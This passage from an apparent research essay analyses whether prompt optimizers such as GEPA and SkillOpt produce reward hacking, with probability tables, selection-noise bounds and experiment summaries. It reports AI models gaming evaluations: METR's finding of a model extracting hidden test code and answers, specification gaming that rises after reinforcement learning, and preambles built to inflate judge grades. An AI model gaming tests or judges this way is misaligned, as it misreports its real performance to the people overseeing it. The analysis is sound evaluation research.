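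The limits on how far a prompt can change a model's behaviour are even weaker when a company combines prompting with other methods. Suppose a prompt raises the share of answers that contain an exploit from 0.1% to 10%, and the company then returns the highest-scoring of 20 answers. If the judge always scores exploits highest, 88% of the returned answers contain one, compared with 2% without the prompt. Wahi points out that the best-of-n bound here measures distance from the prompted model, not from the original one.

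### How much one prompt has changed a model

In a tic-tac-toe experiment, prompt optimization greatly reduced the variety of a model's games. Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, used GEPA to optimize the prompt of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. Against an opponent that chose at random among the free cells on the most winning lines, the model played 96 different games out of 200 before optimization and 6 with the best GEPA prompt. Against a minimax player, which searches ahead for the best move, it played 2 different games out of 200 with the optimized prompt.

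The model's rating improved modestly but remained well below that of a simple program that takes or blocks immediate wins and otherwise doesn't plan. The prompt changed the model's choice of moves much more than how well it played. Sha and colleagues conclude that improving the model's knowledge of the game would require changing its weights.

This was not reward hacking, since winning was the real goal. The change in any single move was also smaller than the number of different games suggests. A model that chooses its favourite move 60% of the time will play only favourites over four moves in 13% of games, compared with 96% of games if it chooses its favourite 99% of the time. Moderate changes at each step can therefore greatly change a whole sequence, which also matters for systems that carry out long tasks.

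No one appears to have published a measurement of the KL divergence between a model's answers under its seed prompt and under an optimized one. Measuring it requires token probabilities, which companies that host models often don't provide. Wahi also warns that estimates for long answers can take a lot of compute or be noisy.

A few studies come close to measuring how much KL an optimized prompt produces. Aleksandrov and colleagues compared GEPA with methods that learn a prompt made of numbers instead of words. Transferring the difference in one late internal state from the model under one prompt to the model under another closed 83% to 92% of the KL between the two sets of next-token predictions, but the size of that KL can't be determined from these percentages. Tiwari and colleagues report up to 70% less KL for their combined method than for reinforcement learning at equal reward, but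 this measures how far the weights moved, not the effect of an optimized prompt alone. *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (2025) counted reasoning steps before and after prompt optimization. The total fell, although calculation and logical reasoning became more common on maths problems. Without direct KL measurements, nobody can place a real prompt optimizer on the same scale as the reinforcement learning runs of the 2022 experiment.

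### Exploits the model already knows

The task model in a prompt optimization run has usually been through reinforcement learning already. If that training has made an exploit fairly common, a prompt needs to change the model's behaviour only a little to make it use the exploit every time. Raising the exploit's frequency from 20% to 100% increases its log probability by log 5, or 1.6 nats. If the model used the exploit once in a million attempts, the increase would have to be 13.8 nats.

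Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight test settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users didn't want. They compared four pairs of open-weight models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the later model used exploits more often than the earlier one, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Some of the increase may reflect greater skill, because the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in complicated tasks to cheat. The researchers also couldn't tell whether training had rewarded similar exploits or taught a general style of reasoning that leads to them.

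One of their settings resembles something a prompt optimizer might write. The prompt contains a multiple-choice question and a statement that the grader will give the most points for a particular wrong answer. The models could act on that information without learning a new skill, and this setting had one of the three highest average exploit rates.

Instructions can also reduce exploits. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told the models not to use the specific exploit in each setting, exploit rates fell for every model except one whose rate was already low. Rates fell almost to zero in a simulated sales job but changed much less in the coding settings. Some exploits are therefore close enough to a model's default behaviour that it keeps using them even when explicitly told not to.

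METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier AI systems, reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had evaluated in its ReAct setup, the program that lets a model act as an agent. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task prohibited. In one task, the model put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

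The cheating was frequent enough to make METR's main measurement unreliable. METR estimates the length of the software tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a human. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

METR was measuring the model's abilities, not searching for a prompt that would make it cheat. It believes the wording of prompts and tasks can also influence cheating rates, but it doesn't report testing this in its post. The post also doesn't trace the cheating to reinforcement learning, so it supports only the narrower point that a model can cheat without much prompting to do so. OpenAI had to review and approve the post, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

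If a prompt can bring out exploits this easily, the effects of prompt optimization may depend on earlier reinforcement learning. An exploit that becomes common after prompt optimization may have come from that earlier training. Researchers could separate the two effects by running the same prompt optimizer on a model from before and after reinforcement learning.

A reviewer who reads only the optimized prompt could also miss an exploit that the model uses without being told to, because the prompt may not mention it. In one experiment in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026), a model built chains of linked words and then had to criticize its own work. A grader read the criticism, so admitting flaws could lower the model's score. In an early version, the model often skipped the criticism even before any optimization. The researchers had to strengthen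 the original instruction before they could study how optimization changed this behaviour.

### Strategies that are hard to put into words

Some learned strategies may be impossible to describe usefully in words. Reinforcement learning can adjust many small tendencies, such as the rhythm of an explanation or the choice between two near-synonyms, without anyone identifying them. If a judge subtly prefers some combination of these, training could exploit that preference while a written instruction could not. Biddulph and Carroll raise this possibility because their optimized prompts didn't always match the reward that training achieved. Prompt optimization probably also couldn't produce an exploit that requires a skill the model lacks, for the same reason that GEPA couldn't make Qwen3-8B good at tic-tac-toe. For such exploits, prompt optimization would be milder than reinforcement learning.

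Aleksandrov and colleagues' main experiment shows that a model with fixed weights can do more than an optimized text prompt gets it to do. A 2-billion-parameter model had to assign up to five labels to online comments. GEPA mainly improved the format of the answers, and most of its advantage over the seed prompt disappeared when the scoring ignored the order of the labels. The two methods that learn numerical prompts also improved the choice of labels. They reached 0.777 and 0.805 on F1, a measure of correct labelling with a maximum of 1, compared with 0.678 for GEPA. The weights were the same in all three cases, so the model was already able to label better than it did with GEPA's prompt, though a better text prompt might exist.

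Prompts can also be text that no person would write. Biddulph and Carroll note that a search guided by the model's gradients can find random-looking strings of tokens that trigger particular behaviours. They don't expect a language model to propose such strings unless it is trained to. An optimizer like GEPA, which has a language model write its prompts, can therefore produce a narrower range of behaviours than arbitrary text can, closer to what a person could produce by giving the model advice.

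Prompt optimization may fall short because the optimizer fails to find a good prompt, even if one exists. When Biddulph and Carroll gave GEPA sample answers from a model that had already undergone reinforcement learning on the same task, the resulting prompts earned more reward. Prompts could therefore convey at least some of what that model had learned in training.

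## How a prompt optimizer finds a flaw in the score

A prompt that triggers an exploit can do harm only if an optimizer writes it and keeps it through several rounds of scoring. GEPA is a useful example because its proposer model receives written feedback as well as scores. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) designed it for systems with one or more prompts, such as a question-answering system where one prompt is for writing search queries and another is for composing the answer. The company with the confident judge has only one prompt.

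### GEPA step by step

Before the search, GEPA splits the training questions into a feedback set and a validation set. The proposer can read the model's attempts at the feedback questions, while GEPA uses the validation questions only for scoring. GEPA scores the starting prompt on every validation question and adds the prompt to the candidate pool. It then repeats the following steps until it has used up its budget of rollouts.

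GEPA begins each round by choosing a parent, the prompt it will revise. It considers every prompt that has the highest score on at least one validation question, unless another prompt does at least as well on all questions and better on some. GEPA picks the parent at random from these prompts, called the Pareto frontier, favouring those that have the highest score on more questions.

An exploit can survive this step even if it usually lowers the score. Suppose one prompt scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8 on four validation questions, and another, which contains the certainty instruction, scores 1.0, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5. The second prompt has a lower average but leads on one question, so GEPA keeps it and chooses it as the parent a quarter of the time. Later revisions may fix its low scores on the other questions. Always revising the prompt with the best average would avoid this, but it makes the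 optimizer less effective. Across four tasks, Agrawal and colleagues measured an average gain of 12.4 points with GEPA's rule and about 6 points with the simpler one. A developer could instead keep the varied pool and remove prompts that do badly on an independent check of quality.

Next, the task model answers a minibatch, a small random batch of feedback questions, under the parent prompt. GEPA records a trace of each attempt, including the model's reasoning and output. If one answer sounds unusually certain and gets an unusually high grade, the proposer can now see the exploit working. Restricting what the task model can access prevents some exploits from appearing. Wahi points out, for example, that an agent can't copy stored answers if it can't inspect them.

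A feedback function then returns a score for each attempt and, where available, text explaining it, such as compiler errors, the parts of a rubric that the answer failed, or a human grader's comments. Feedback is the most direct way for an exploit to enter. A comment such as "This answer lost marks for hedging" may explain the grade accurately, but it also reveals the judge's flaw to the proposer. The company could withhold the judge's comments, but it would also lose useful criticism. It could instead write comments based on reference answers.

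The proposer reads the parent prompt, the traces, the scores and the feedback, then writes a revision. It may turn the judge's preference into an instruction without identifying that preference as a flaw. A person who reviews every edit can stop an exploit at this step, but only if the edit looks suspicious.

The task model answers the same minibatch under the revised prompt, and GEPA discards the revision unless the average score has improved. An exploit that works on the judge will tend to pass this check, but chance strongly affects the result. Suppose the judge passes 60% of answers under the parent prompt and 80% under a revision with an exploit. With five questions in the minibatch and independent results, the revision scores higher 64% of the time. A revision that has no effect scores higher 37% of the time. The check therefore blocks 36% of exploits of this strength, along with the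 same share of real improvements of the same size.

A revision that passes joins the pool, and GEPA scores it on every validation question. The proposer has not seen these questions, so a prompt that only contains memorized answers gains little. *P^2O* (2026), which combines GEPA with reinforcement learning, cites this check as part of its argument that its prompts contain real strategies and not leaked answers. In one of its runs, the proposer typically saw fewer than 300 distinct questions, less than 15% of the hard ones, and a revision also had to improve results on 300 held-out questions. But an instruction to sound certain works just as well on new questions if the same judge grades them. The company could catch it only by validating prompts with a different judge or against reference answers.

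When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score. If two prompts do the task equally well but one also exploits the judge, GEPA will choose that one because its score is higher. An independent check takes the least work at this point because it needs to cover only a few final candidates.

### Other optimizers and their budgets

*Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) describes how OPRO gives the proposer earlier instructions with their scores. The proposer can detect from these that firm wording scored well, but not why. MIPROv2 searches for the best combination of instructions and examples using Bayesian optimization, which chooses what to try next based on the scores so far. An exploit could therefore enter the prompt through an example that demonstrates it, even if no instruction mentions it.

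SkillOpt edits a document of advice that the model reads before each task. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) explains that SkillOpt limits the number of edits per step and accepts a change only if the revised document beats the best score so far on a separate set of tasks. An exploit therefore has to raise the average score to survive, whereas in GEPA it can survive by doing well on a single question.

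Agrawal and colleagues gave GEPA between 1,839 and 7,051 rollouts per task on Qwen3-8B. Other researchers often use far fewer. The limit was 100 in *MEMO* (2026) and 500 in *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026), and *ROMA* (2026) lists 560 for a competition maths benchmark. GEPA uses most of its rollouts for validation, so it can fully score only a few prompts within these budgets. Giummarra and colleagues' GEPA runs included one in which only 3 prompts reached full validation and another in which only 9 did, each on 100 questions. Their SkillOpt runs scored 20 edits on 50 or 100 tasks.

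Even a small search can favor a prompt for something its developers didn't intend to reward. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) used GEPA to improve a prompt for an agent that asks questions, and the search scored 25 candidates. The winning prompt's apparent advantage came entirely from its length, because the original prompt did equally well when the researchers padded it with meaningless text to the same length. A reviewer who looked for a suspicious instruction in the winning prompt would not have found the cause. However, the advantage was too small to distinguish from chance on 24 fresh tasks, so this was not an exploit with a large, reliable effect.

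### What the comparison with GRPO measures

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that compares each answer's score with the average for the same question. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts per task to train Qwen3-8B. The average score over six tasks rose from 45.2 to 48.9 with GRPO and to 54.9 with GEPA. GEPA did better on five of the tasks, but GRPO scored higher on AIME-2025, a set of competition maths problems, with 38.0 to GEPA's 32.0.

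The best-known result from this comparison is that GEPA needed up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO. That ratio comes from IFBench, a test of instruction following, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. Nobody could have known at that point that the search would find nothing better, and GEPA's complete runs used only 3 to 13 times fewer rollouts. Rollout counts also leave out the computation that the proposer uses to read traces and write prompts. Still, GEPA learned from only 79 to 737 rollouts, excluding validation, to reach its best prompts.

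This is evidence about search efficiency, not about reward hacking. The researchers tested the final systems on new questions but used each task's own metric, so any exploit of the metric would have raised the test scores too. Efficient search could increase or reduce hacking. A method that quickly turns feedback into useful instructions might turn it into exploits just as quickly, or it might reach good results before trying many exploits.

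Later comparisons have been mixed. *Naive Prompt Optimization* (Chang and Chen, 2026) dropped GEPA's pool of prompts and had a "teacher" model repeatedly revise a single prompt using feedback from rollouts. This method matched or beat GEPA with fewer rollouts, and its advantage grew with stronger teachers. In interactive games it was broadly competitive with GEPA, although GRPO did better on some tasks less suited to prompt optimization.

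In *PrefPO* (2026), GEPA led on two of nine tasks and MIPROv2 on three, whereas Agrawal and colleagues had reported that GEPA beat MIPROv2 on every benchmark. Giummarra and colleagues found that GEPA raised Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy on maths problems from 82.8% to 90.4%, but on a question-answering task it returned the starting prompt unchanged.

Chang and Chen's result matters most for the argument that small searches apply little optimization pressure. If a stronger teacher can partly replace a more elaborate search, the number of candidates will become a worse measure of that pressure as proposer models improve.

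### The chance of finding an exploit

The number of attempts matters most when the search is blind. The earlier formula for blind search, 1 − (1 − q)^k, gives the chance that at least one of k attempts contains the exploit, where q is the chance that a single attempt does. The table applies it to two small prompt searches, a GRPO run of 24,000 rollouts, and a run of 300,000 rollouts. Agrawal and colleagues note that some recent studies use hundreds of thousands of rollouts.

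| Chance per attempt | 3 attempts | 20 attempts | 24,000 attempts | 300,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 64% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.02% | 21% | 95% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0003% | 0.002% | 2.4% | 26% |

A longer run has the largest advantage for exploits that appear about once in 1,000 attempts. A search with 20 proposals will probably miss such an exploit, while a run of 24,000 attempts will contain about 24 examples. The advantage is much smaller for common exploits, though GEPA's minibatch check makes a small search somewhat less likely to keep one. If an exploit has a 5% chance of appearing in each proposal and a 64% chance of passing the check, there is a 48% chance that at least one of 20 proposals contains the exploit and passes.

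These columns compare different kinds of attempts. A proposal is a whole prompt, whereas a GRPO rollout is one answer, and certainty may be much more common in answers than in instructions. In reinforcement learning, earlier attempts also affect later ones. Once a partial exploit has earned some reward, training makes it more common, which can make the model more likely to find the complete exploit. Training can also make the answers less varied early on, and the model may then never try the behaviour that would have led to the exploit.

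A prompt optimizer's proposer can also find an exploit in the task model's answers. In each GEPA round, the task model answers the minibatch before and after the revision, and the proposer reads only the first set of answers before writing the revision. GEPA needed 79 to 737 training rollouts, so the proposer read at most about 40 to 370 of them. An exploit that occurs in one answer in 1,000 would have a 4% chance of appearing at least once in 40 answers and a 31% chance in 370. The proposer would still have to identify why that answer scored well.

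A small candidate pool should limit which exploits a prompt optimizer finds more than it limits how much the system uses an exploit once found, because the optimizer can put the exploit into an instruction that applies to every answer immediately. In reinforcement learning, 24 confident answers scattered across a run may only slightly increase the frequency of confident answers, and the exploit may take many more updates to become common.

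Agrawal and colleagues tested something close to the second half of this claim by reversing GEPA's score. They had it search for an addition to the prompt that made GPT-5 Mini solve fewer maths problems, without changing or contradicting the task. The winning prompt added a few unrelated facts about animals and geography. With this prompt, GPT-5 Mini's success rate on AIME-2025 was 10%, compared with 76% with the original. Most responses ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer.

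This result shows that one readable prompt from a text search can ruin performance on questions not used in the search. Nothing in the prompt would lead a reviewer to expect such a collapse. Because the researchers deliberately rewarded failure, the result does not show how often GEPA hacks an ordinary score.

### What written feedback adds

A small pool of proposals is least likely to include an exploit when the proposals are blind. Written feedback can make this much more likely, even if it doesn't make an exploit nearly certain as in the earlier example. If comments from the judge raise the chance that each proposal contains the exploit from 0.1% to 20%, the chance that at least one does is 49% in a pool of three and 89% in a pool of ten.

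One reason is that a reward contains little information. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit, and only if both outcomes are equally likely. If one attempt in 1,000 passes, the average result carries 0.011 bits, because it is nearly always the expected failure. A judge's choice among ten grades carries at most 3.3 bits. Identifying one idea among 1,000 equally likely ones takes about 10 bits, or at least ten pass-or-fail results on average, even with perfectly chosen tests. A single comment that confident answers score higher can provide all 10 bits.

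Even a long reinforcement learning run gets fairly little information from its scores. If all 24,000 rewards are pass or fail, they carry at most 24,000 bits, or 3 kilobytes, about a page of plain text. The instruction "State your answer with certainty." takes up 33 bytes. It can be this short because the model can already interpret it, so a large change in behaviour need not require much new information.

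One of Agrawal and colleagues' coding experiments shows how outside information can enter a prompt. GPT-4o wrote programs for a specialized AMD processor and was scored on the share of the processor's vector capacity that the programs used. It averaged 4.25% when it could revise its code up to ten times. The researchers then used GEPA to optimize the prompt, with feedback that included relevant sections of technical manuals when a program failed. With a single prompt from this process, GPT-4o averaged 26.85% without access to the manuals while writing the code.

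The improvement was real, though the researchers describe the results as early. The experiment also changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the feedback contributed. But a judge's rubric or comments could enter a prompt the same way as a technical manual. If those comments reflect a flaw in the judge, the proposer may write that flaw into the prompt as advice.

Written feedback doesn't always help. In *Reflective Context Learning*, Vassilyev, Berrios and colleagues (2026) compare the proposer's diagnosis to a gradient, the calculation that tells a training algorithm how to change the weights. They caution that a diagnosis can be wrong, vague or contradictory in ways a gradient can't. A diagnosis of one unusual failure may also lead to a rule that worsens performance on other tasks. In their view, the quality of the diagnosis limits progress more than the breadth of the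 search does, now that models follow instructions well.

The proposer can also miss the real problem. In *Reflection in the Dark*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2026) started GEPA from a defective prompt for school-level maths problems, and accuracy fell from 23.81% to 13.50%. A proposer that fails to diagnose a defect in its own prompt may also fail to identify a subtle flaw in a judge. Better diagnosis would remove both limits, so making prompt optimizers more useful could also make them better at finding exploits.

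### When a proposer might refuse

A proposer may recognize an exploit and refuse to write it, which an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can't do. Refusals make each proposal less likely to contain the exploit, but the search may still find it. If feedback would lead a proposer to write the exploit 20% of the time and it refuses in nine out of ten of those cases, the chance per proposal falls to 2%. Ten proposals would still include the exploit at least once 18% of the time.

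Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, studied refusals in simulated settings where a model could score well by finding loopholes in regulations. Safeguards mostly responded to explicitly harmful prompts. They rarely intervened when the task was presented as ordinary score maximization, as a prompt optimizer usually presents it.

A proposer that shares the evaluator's preferences might, even without feedback, write in a way the evaluator overvalues. In *Don't `Well, Actually' Me*, the researchers used Gemini 3 Flash both for evaluation and for proposing revisions. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (Alazraki, Tan and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that judge models usually prefer their own answers to those of other models. Using a different model as the proposer might reduce this problem, but the two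 models could still share a preference for long or confident answers.

### Text search with a large budget

Prompt optimization can use a large budget. Alazraki and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write preambles, which are instructions placed before a question, with a judge's grades as the reward. A separate task model answered the questions, and only the preamble writer's weights changed.

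The preamble writer produced two preambles for each training question. The task model answered the question once with each preamble, and the judge graded the answers from 1 to 10. Training made the writer favour the preamble that led to the better grade. A KL penalty limited how far the writer moved from its original behaviour, but the researchers chose a weak one because the preambles didn't need to read well. They used results on separate validation questions to stop training early.

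They then measured the effect on MT-Bench, a set of 160 open-ended questions in two-turn conversations:

| Task model | Judge's grade without preamble | With trained preambles | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 7.29 | 7.93 | 0.64 |
| Command R | 7.83 | 8.18 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 8.06 | 8.22 | 0.16 |

The gains were moderate, and the largest was for the combination of models on which the researchers had tuned their training settings. For Llama, adding a fixed phrase from earlier work to finished answers brought the grade to 8.17. This differs from the result with the trained preambles by 0.05, which is less than the variation between runs. Llama's grades were already high, which may have left less room for improvement.

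Alazraki and colleagues designed the system as an attack on judge models, but some of the higher grades may reflect better answers. Their results are clearer about detection, because human evaluators rarely flagged the answers and a standard test for unnatural text didn't flag them either. The preamble writer also worked with task models and judges that the researchers hadn't used to train it.

The experiment weakens two of the arguments for expecting text search to produce only mild hacking. A trained preamble writer can learn from far more graded answers than a typical GEPA run uses, and it can write a different preamble for each question instead of using one instruction for all. The best preambles also varied widely in fluency, so a reviewer can't count on finding a readable description of the exploit.

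More computation does not help much if the search is inefficient. Alazraki and colleagues considered searching for a new universal phrase on their own training questions, using an existing method that tests every word in a 20,000-word vocabulary at each of four positions. They ruled it out because they estimated it would take 4 billion calls to the judge. That estimate implies a training set of about 50,000 questions, so even a full pass with two preambles per question would take about 100,000 judge calls, 40,000 times fewer than the word-by-word search.

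Researchers now also train models to write prompts for ordinary tasks. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) uses GRPO to train a model that writes prompts for other models, which it reaches only through an online service. *RLPE* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a 9-billion-parameter model to write prompts, and compares it with GEPA at GEPA's highest preset budget. For systems like these, the number of graded attempts and the information in the feedback indicate optimization pressure better than whether the result is a prompt or a new set of weights.

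## Overfitting a small validation set versus exploiting the evaluator

A prompt that wins an optimizer's search often scores lower when developers test it again, but the drop is not always due to reward hacking. The prompt may have scored well on the validation questions by chance, or it may contain answers to particular cases from the search. Both advantages disappear on new questions. If the prompt exploits the evaluator, as the certainty instruction does, its advantage lasts even on new questions, until an independent evaluator grades the answers.

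Developers can tell overfitting from exploiting the evaluator by measuring the gain over the starting prompt in four ways. Suppose the company's 20-point gain is the sum of 3 points from real improvement, 12 from the exploit, and 5 from luck and memorized cases.

| | Same evaluator | Independent evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Old inputs | 20 points. This is the optimizer's own figure, with all three parts mixed together. | 8 points. The exploit's 12 points are gone, but luck and memorized cases remain. |
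| New inputs | 15 points. Luck and memorized cases are gone, but the exploit remains. | 3 points. Only the real improvement remains. |

Testing on new questions is standard practice in machine learning, but it gives the company only the result in the lower left cell, where the exploit still works. The result in the lower right cell is only as reliable as the second evaluator, which may share the judge's flaw. The comparison should also use gains rather than raw scores, because the new questions may be harder or easier than the old ones.

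Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, measured three of the four cells. They used GEPA to optimize two prompts of an agent that searches a fixed collection of documents and writes reports with citations. Language model judges graded the reports. The reward rose from 0.672 to 0.874 on the 24 validation tasks. On 500 tasks about topics that the optimizer had never seen, it rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain about 60% smaller. This smaller gain persisted under a judge from a different model family, so it is unlikely to come from an exploit specific to the original judge.

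Memorization probably does not explain the lost gain, although nearly half of the winning prompt's words were an answer key to the training questions. When Lumer and colleagues tested the prompt on those questions, the answer key earned no extra reward. It is also very unlikely to have raised the validation score, since the training and validation tasks had no topics in common. The researchers attribute the lost gain to choosing among prompts using a small sample and a noisy judge.

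### How much a lucky prompt can gain

Suppose an optimizer compares k candidate prompts on the same n questions, and none is really better than the starting prompt. Let σ be the standard deviation, across questions, of a candidate's score minus the starting prompt's score. The average of these differences then has a standard error of σ/√n. Any one candidate is as likely to look worse as better, but the optimizer keeps the one that looks best.

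If the averages follow bell curves, each can be written as σ/√n times a standard normal variable Z. For any positive number t,

e^(t·E[max Z]) ≤ E[e^(t·max Z)] ≤ k · e^(t²/2).

The second step holds because the largest of k positive terms can't exceed their sum. Taking logarithms gives E[max Z] ≤ (ln k)/t + t/2. The right side is smallest at t = √(2 ln k), where it equals √(2 ln k). The expected spurious gain is therefore at most

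(σ/√n) · √(2 ln k).

Giummarra and colleagues apply this formula to their own optimization runs. In one, GEPA scored 9 candidates on all 100 questions, and σ was 0.181. The standard error is 0.181/10 = 0.0181 and √(2 ln 9) is 2.10, so luck alone could be expected to add at most 3.8 points on a 100-point scale.

Hu and Tang (2026) point out in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that this estimate is too high for small pools. The exact expected maximum of nine independent standard normal variables is 1.49, which would give 2.7 points. The formula also assumes that σ is the same for every candidate and that the candidates' validation scores did not influence how the proposer wrote them, which is rarely true of real optimizers.

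Correlation between candidates lowers the figure further. Every candidate is compared with the same starting prompt on the same questions, so if the starting prompt scored low by chance on a few of them, all the candidates look better. Rewrites of one prompt also share much of their text. If the errors of any two candidates have a correlation of ρ, the expected maximum is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.5, nine candidates produce about as much spurious gain as four independent ones. Hu and Tang's measurements imply correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.56.

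The number of candidates has little influence in this formula. Going from 9 candidates to 900 raises the spurious gain by only 76%, whereas cutting the validation set to a quarter of its size doubles it. A small search therefore doesn't avoid selection noise if its validation set is also small.

Hu and Tang tested the effect of the validation set's size. Small Qwen models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions for classification and maths tasks with known answers. In each round, the program compared four rewrites and kept the best if it beat the current instruction. The final validation score exceeded accuracy on 600 separate questions by 13 to 20 points with 16 validation questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. GEPA and MIPROv2 also overstated their gains with 16 validation questions, by up to 26 and 7 points respectively.

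Selection noise can in principle make a system worse. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of proposals in Hu and Tang's experiments improved on the current instruction. If every proposal is slightly harmful and the program draws new validation questions each round, it will sometimes accept a harmful change that scored well by luck. Quality then declines even though each accepted change measured as an improvement, which is a strong Goodhart effect without any exploit. This decline appeared in their exploratory runs but not in their preregistered ones, which reused the same questions. One possible reason is that a prompt with a lucky score is hard to beat on those questions, so the program accepts fewer changes afterwards.

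### The two-model study

Giummarra and colleagues ran GEPA and SkillOpt on two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. The tasks were HotpotQA, where the model answers questions by combining facts from several paragraphs, and MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems. Both optimizers started from a one-line instruction and used Claude Opus 4.8 as the proposer. The researchers compared the optimized prompts with the one-line instruction on 500 new HotpotQA questions and 250 new maths problems.

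They scored every answer with fixed rules and no judge model. For HotpotQA they used F1, which here measures word overlap with the reference answer, and for MATH-500 they used exact match after some standardization of notation. This removes one source of noise, because the same answer always gets the same score.

They also ran a simulation to estimate how much luck could add. They shifted each run's score differences to average zero, flipped their signs at random, kept the best of k simulated candidates, and repeated this 20,000 times. The table shows the four DeepSeek runs, in points. GEPA's gains are on a combined score that also counts correct formatting and completed requests, while SkillOpt's are on F1 or exact match.

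| Run | Questions (n) | Candidates (k) | Formula | Simulated luck: median, 95th percentile | Gain in selection | Gain on test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 100 | 9 | 3.8 | 2.6, 4.6 | +1.3 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 100 | 20 | 7.9 | 5.9, 9.1 | +0.8 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 50 | 20 | 8.3 | 6.2, 9.8 | +6.0 | +0.4 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 100 | 3 | 3.4 | 1.9, 4.9 | +6.0 | +4.4 |

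Three of the four gains were smaller than the median gain from luck in the simulation, and none of the three carried over to the test. The fourth exceeded the 95th percentile and did carry over. This fits the noise explanation well, but each case was run only once. The simulation also does not account for the dependence between successive proposals, and the researchers treat the formula as a diagnostic instead of a threshold for accepting changes.

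SkillOpt's HotpotQA run lowered the test score the most. The one edit it accepted, out of 20, told the model to include qualifiers attached to an answer, such as "8,211 at the 2010 census" instead of "8,211". A few reference answers in the selection set probably contained such qualifiers, but on the test the longer answers generally matched the references less well. The researchers attribute the loss to SkillOpt's whole document of advice rather than to that instruction alone, because GEPA's prompt contained a similar instruction and lost only 0.6 points of F1.

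A harmful edit can pass such a check. With σ = 0.323 and 100 questions, the standard error is 3.2 points. An edit that lowers the true score by 6.2 points would still score higher than the starting prompt about 2.7% of the time. If all 20 edits were that harmful and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one would pass is about 43%.

The researchers ran the whole procedure on Qwen twice because server failures had disrupted many answers in the first run. In the rerun, GEPA's maths gain carried over again. SkillOpt gained 6 points on maths in selection and 3.6 on the test, but the test gain was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On HotpotQA, SkillOpt's selection score rose from 62.0 to 77.6, but its test score fell by 3.2 points. In the first run, SkillOpt's document had lowered the score on the same test by only 0.3 points.

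A gain of 15.6 points is probably too large to be luck, since the formula gives only 7.9 if Qwen's σ was similar to DeepSeek's. The starting instruction scored 62.0 on the selection questions and 82.2 on the test, which suggests that something else was lowering scores during optimization. SkillOpt's new text instructed the model to respond immediately and never return an empty answer. This may have fixed failures that were common during optimization but rare on the test, in which case the gain was neither luck nor an exploit.

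### Why a loss on new questions is not in itself reward hacking

The SkillOpt edit that lost 6.2 points was a selection failure. The researchers used the same scoring rule for selection and testing, so an exploit of that rule should have raised the test score too, but the rule penalized the behaviour on most new questions. The lower score does not necessarily mean that the answers became worse for a reader. F1 deducts points for the extra words in "8,211 at the 2010 census", which a reader would accept as a correct population figure.

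Memorized answers are a borderline case. Lumer and colleagues count them as reward hacking because the reward rises without any improvement in the agent's general behaviour. This is reasonable if the memorized answers do raise the score, since the optimizer is then exploiting its access to the questions, though the exploit stops working as soon as the questions change. Luck isn't reward hacking, whether or not memorization counts, because the evaluator isn't overvaluing any behaviour.

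The run that transferred successfully comes closer to reward hacking than the three that failed. Giummarra and colleagues examined every test problem on which DeepSeek's result changed with GEPA's maths prompt. The model gained 18 correct answers and lost 4, a net improvement of 5.6 percentage points. In 12 of the 18 cases, the original prompt had led the model to use up its output limit without giving an answer. In the other 6, the original answer was already correct, but the scorer rejected its form, such as "106" where it required "106°". The researchers found no case in which the new prompt had corrected faulty mathematical reasoning.

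The 12 completed answers are useful to anyone who wants a solution. The 6 reformatted ones raise the score by 2.4 points without improving the mathematics, so under the broad definition they are a mild form of reward hacking, although a correct answer in the required format has some value. The test on new problems didn't separate the two kinds because it used the same scorer. To tell them apart, the researchers had to look at the answers, which amounts to an independent evaluation.

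### Prompts that fill up with particular cases

Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, studied a command-line agent on 22 hard tasks from the Terminal-Bench 2.0 benchmark. They gave GEPA 200 rollouts to improve the agent's prompt on 12 of the tasks, tested the agent on all 22, and then gave GEPA another 200 rollouts on the full set.

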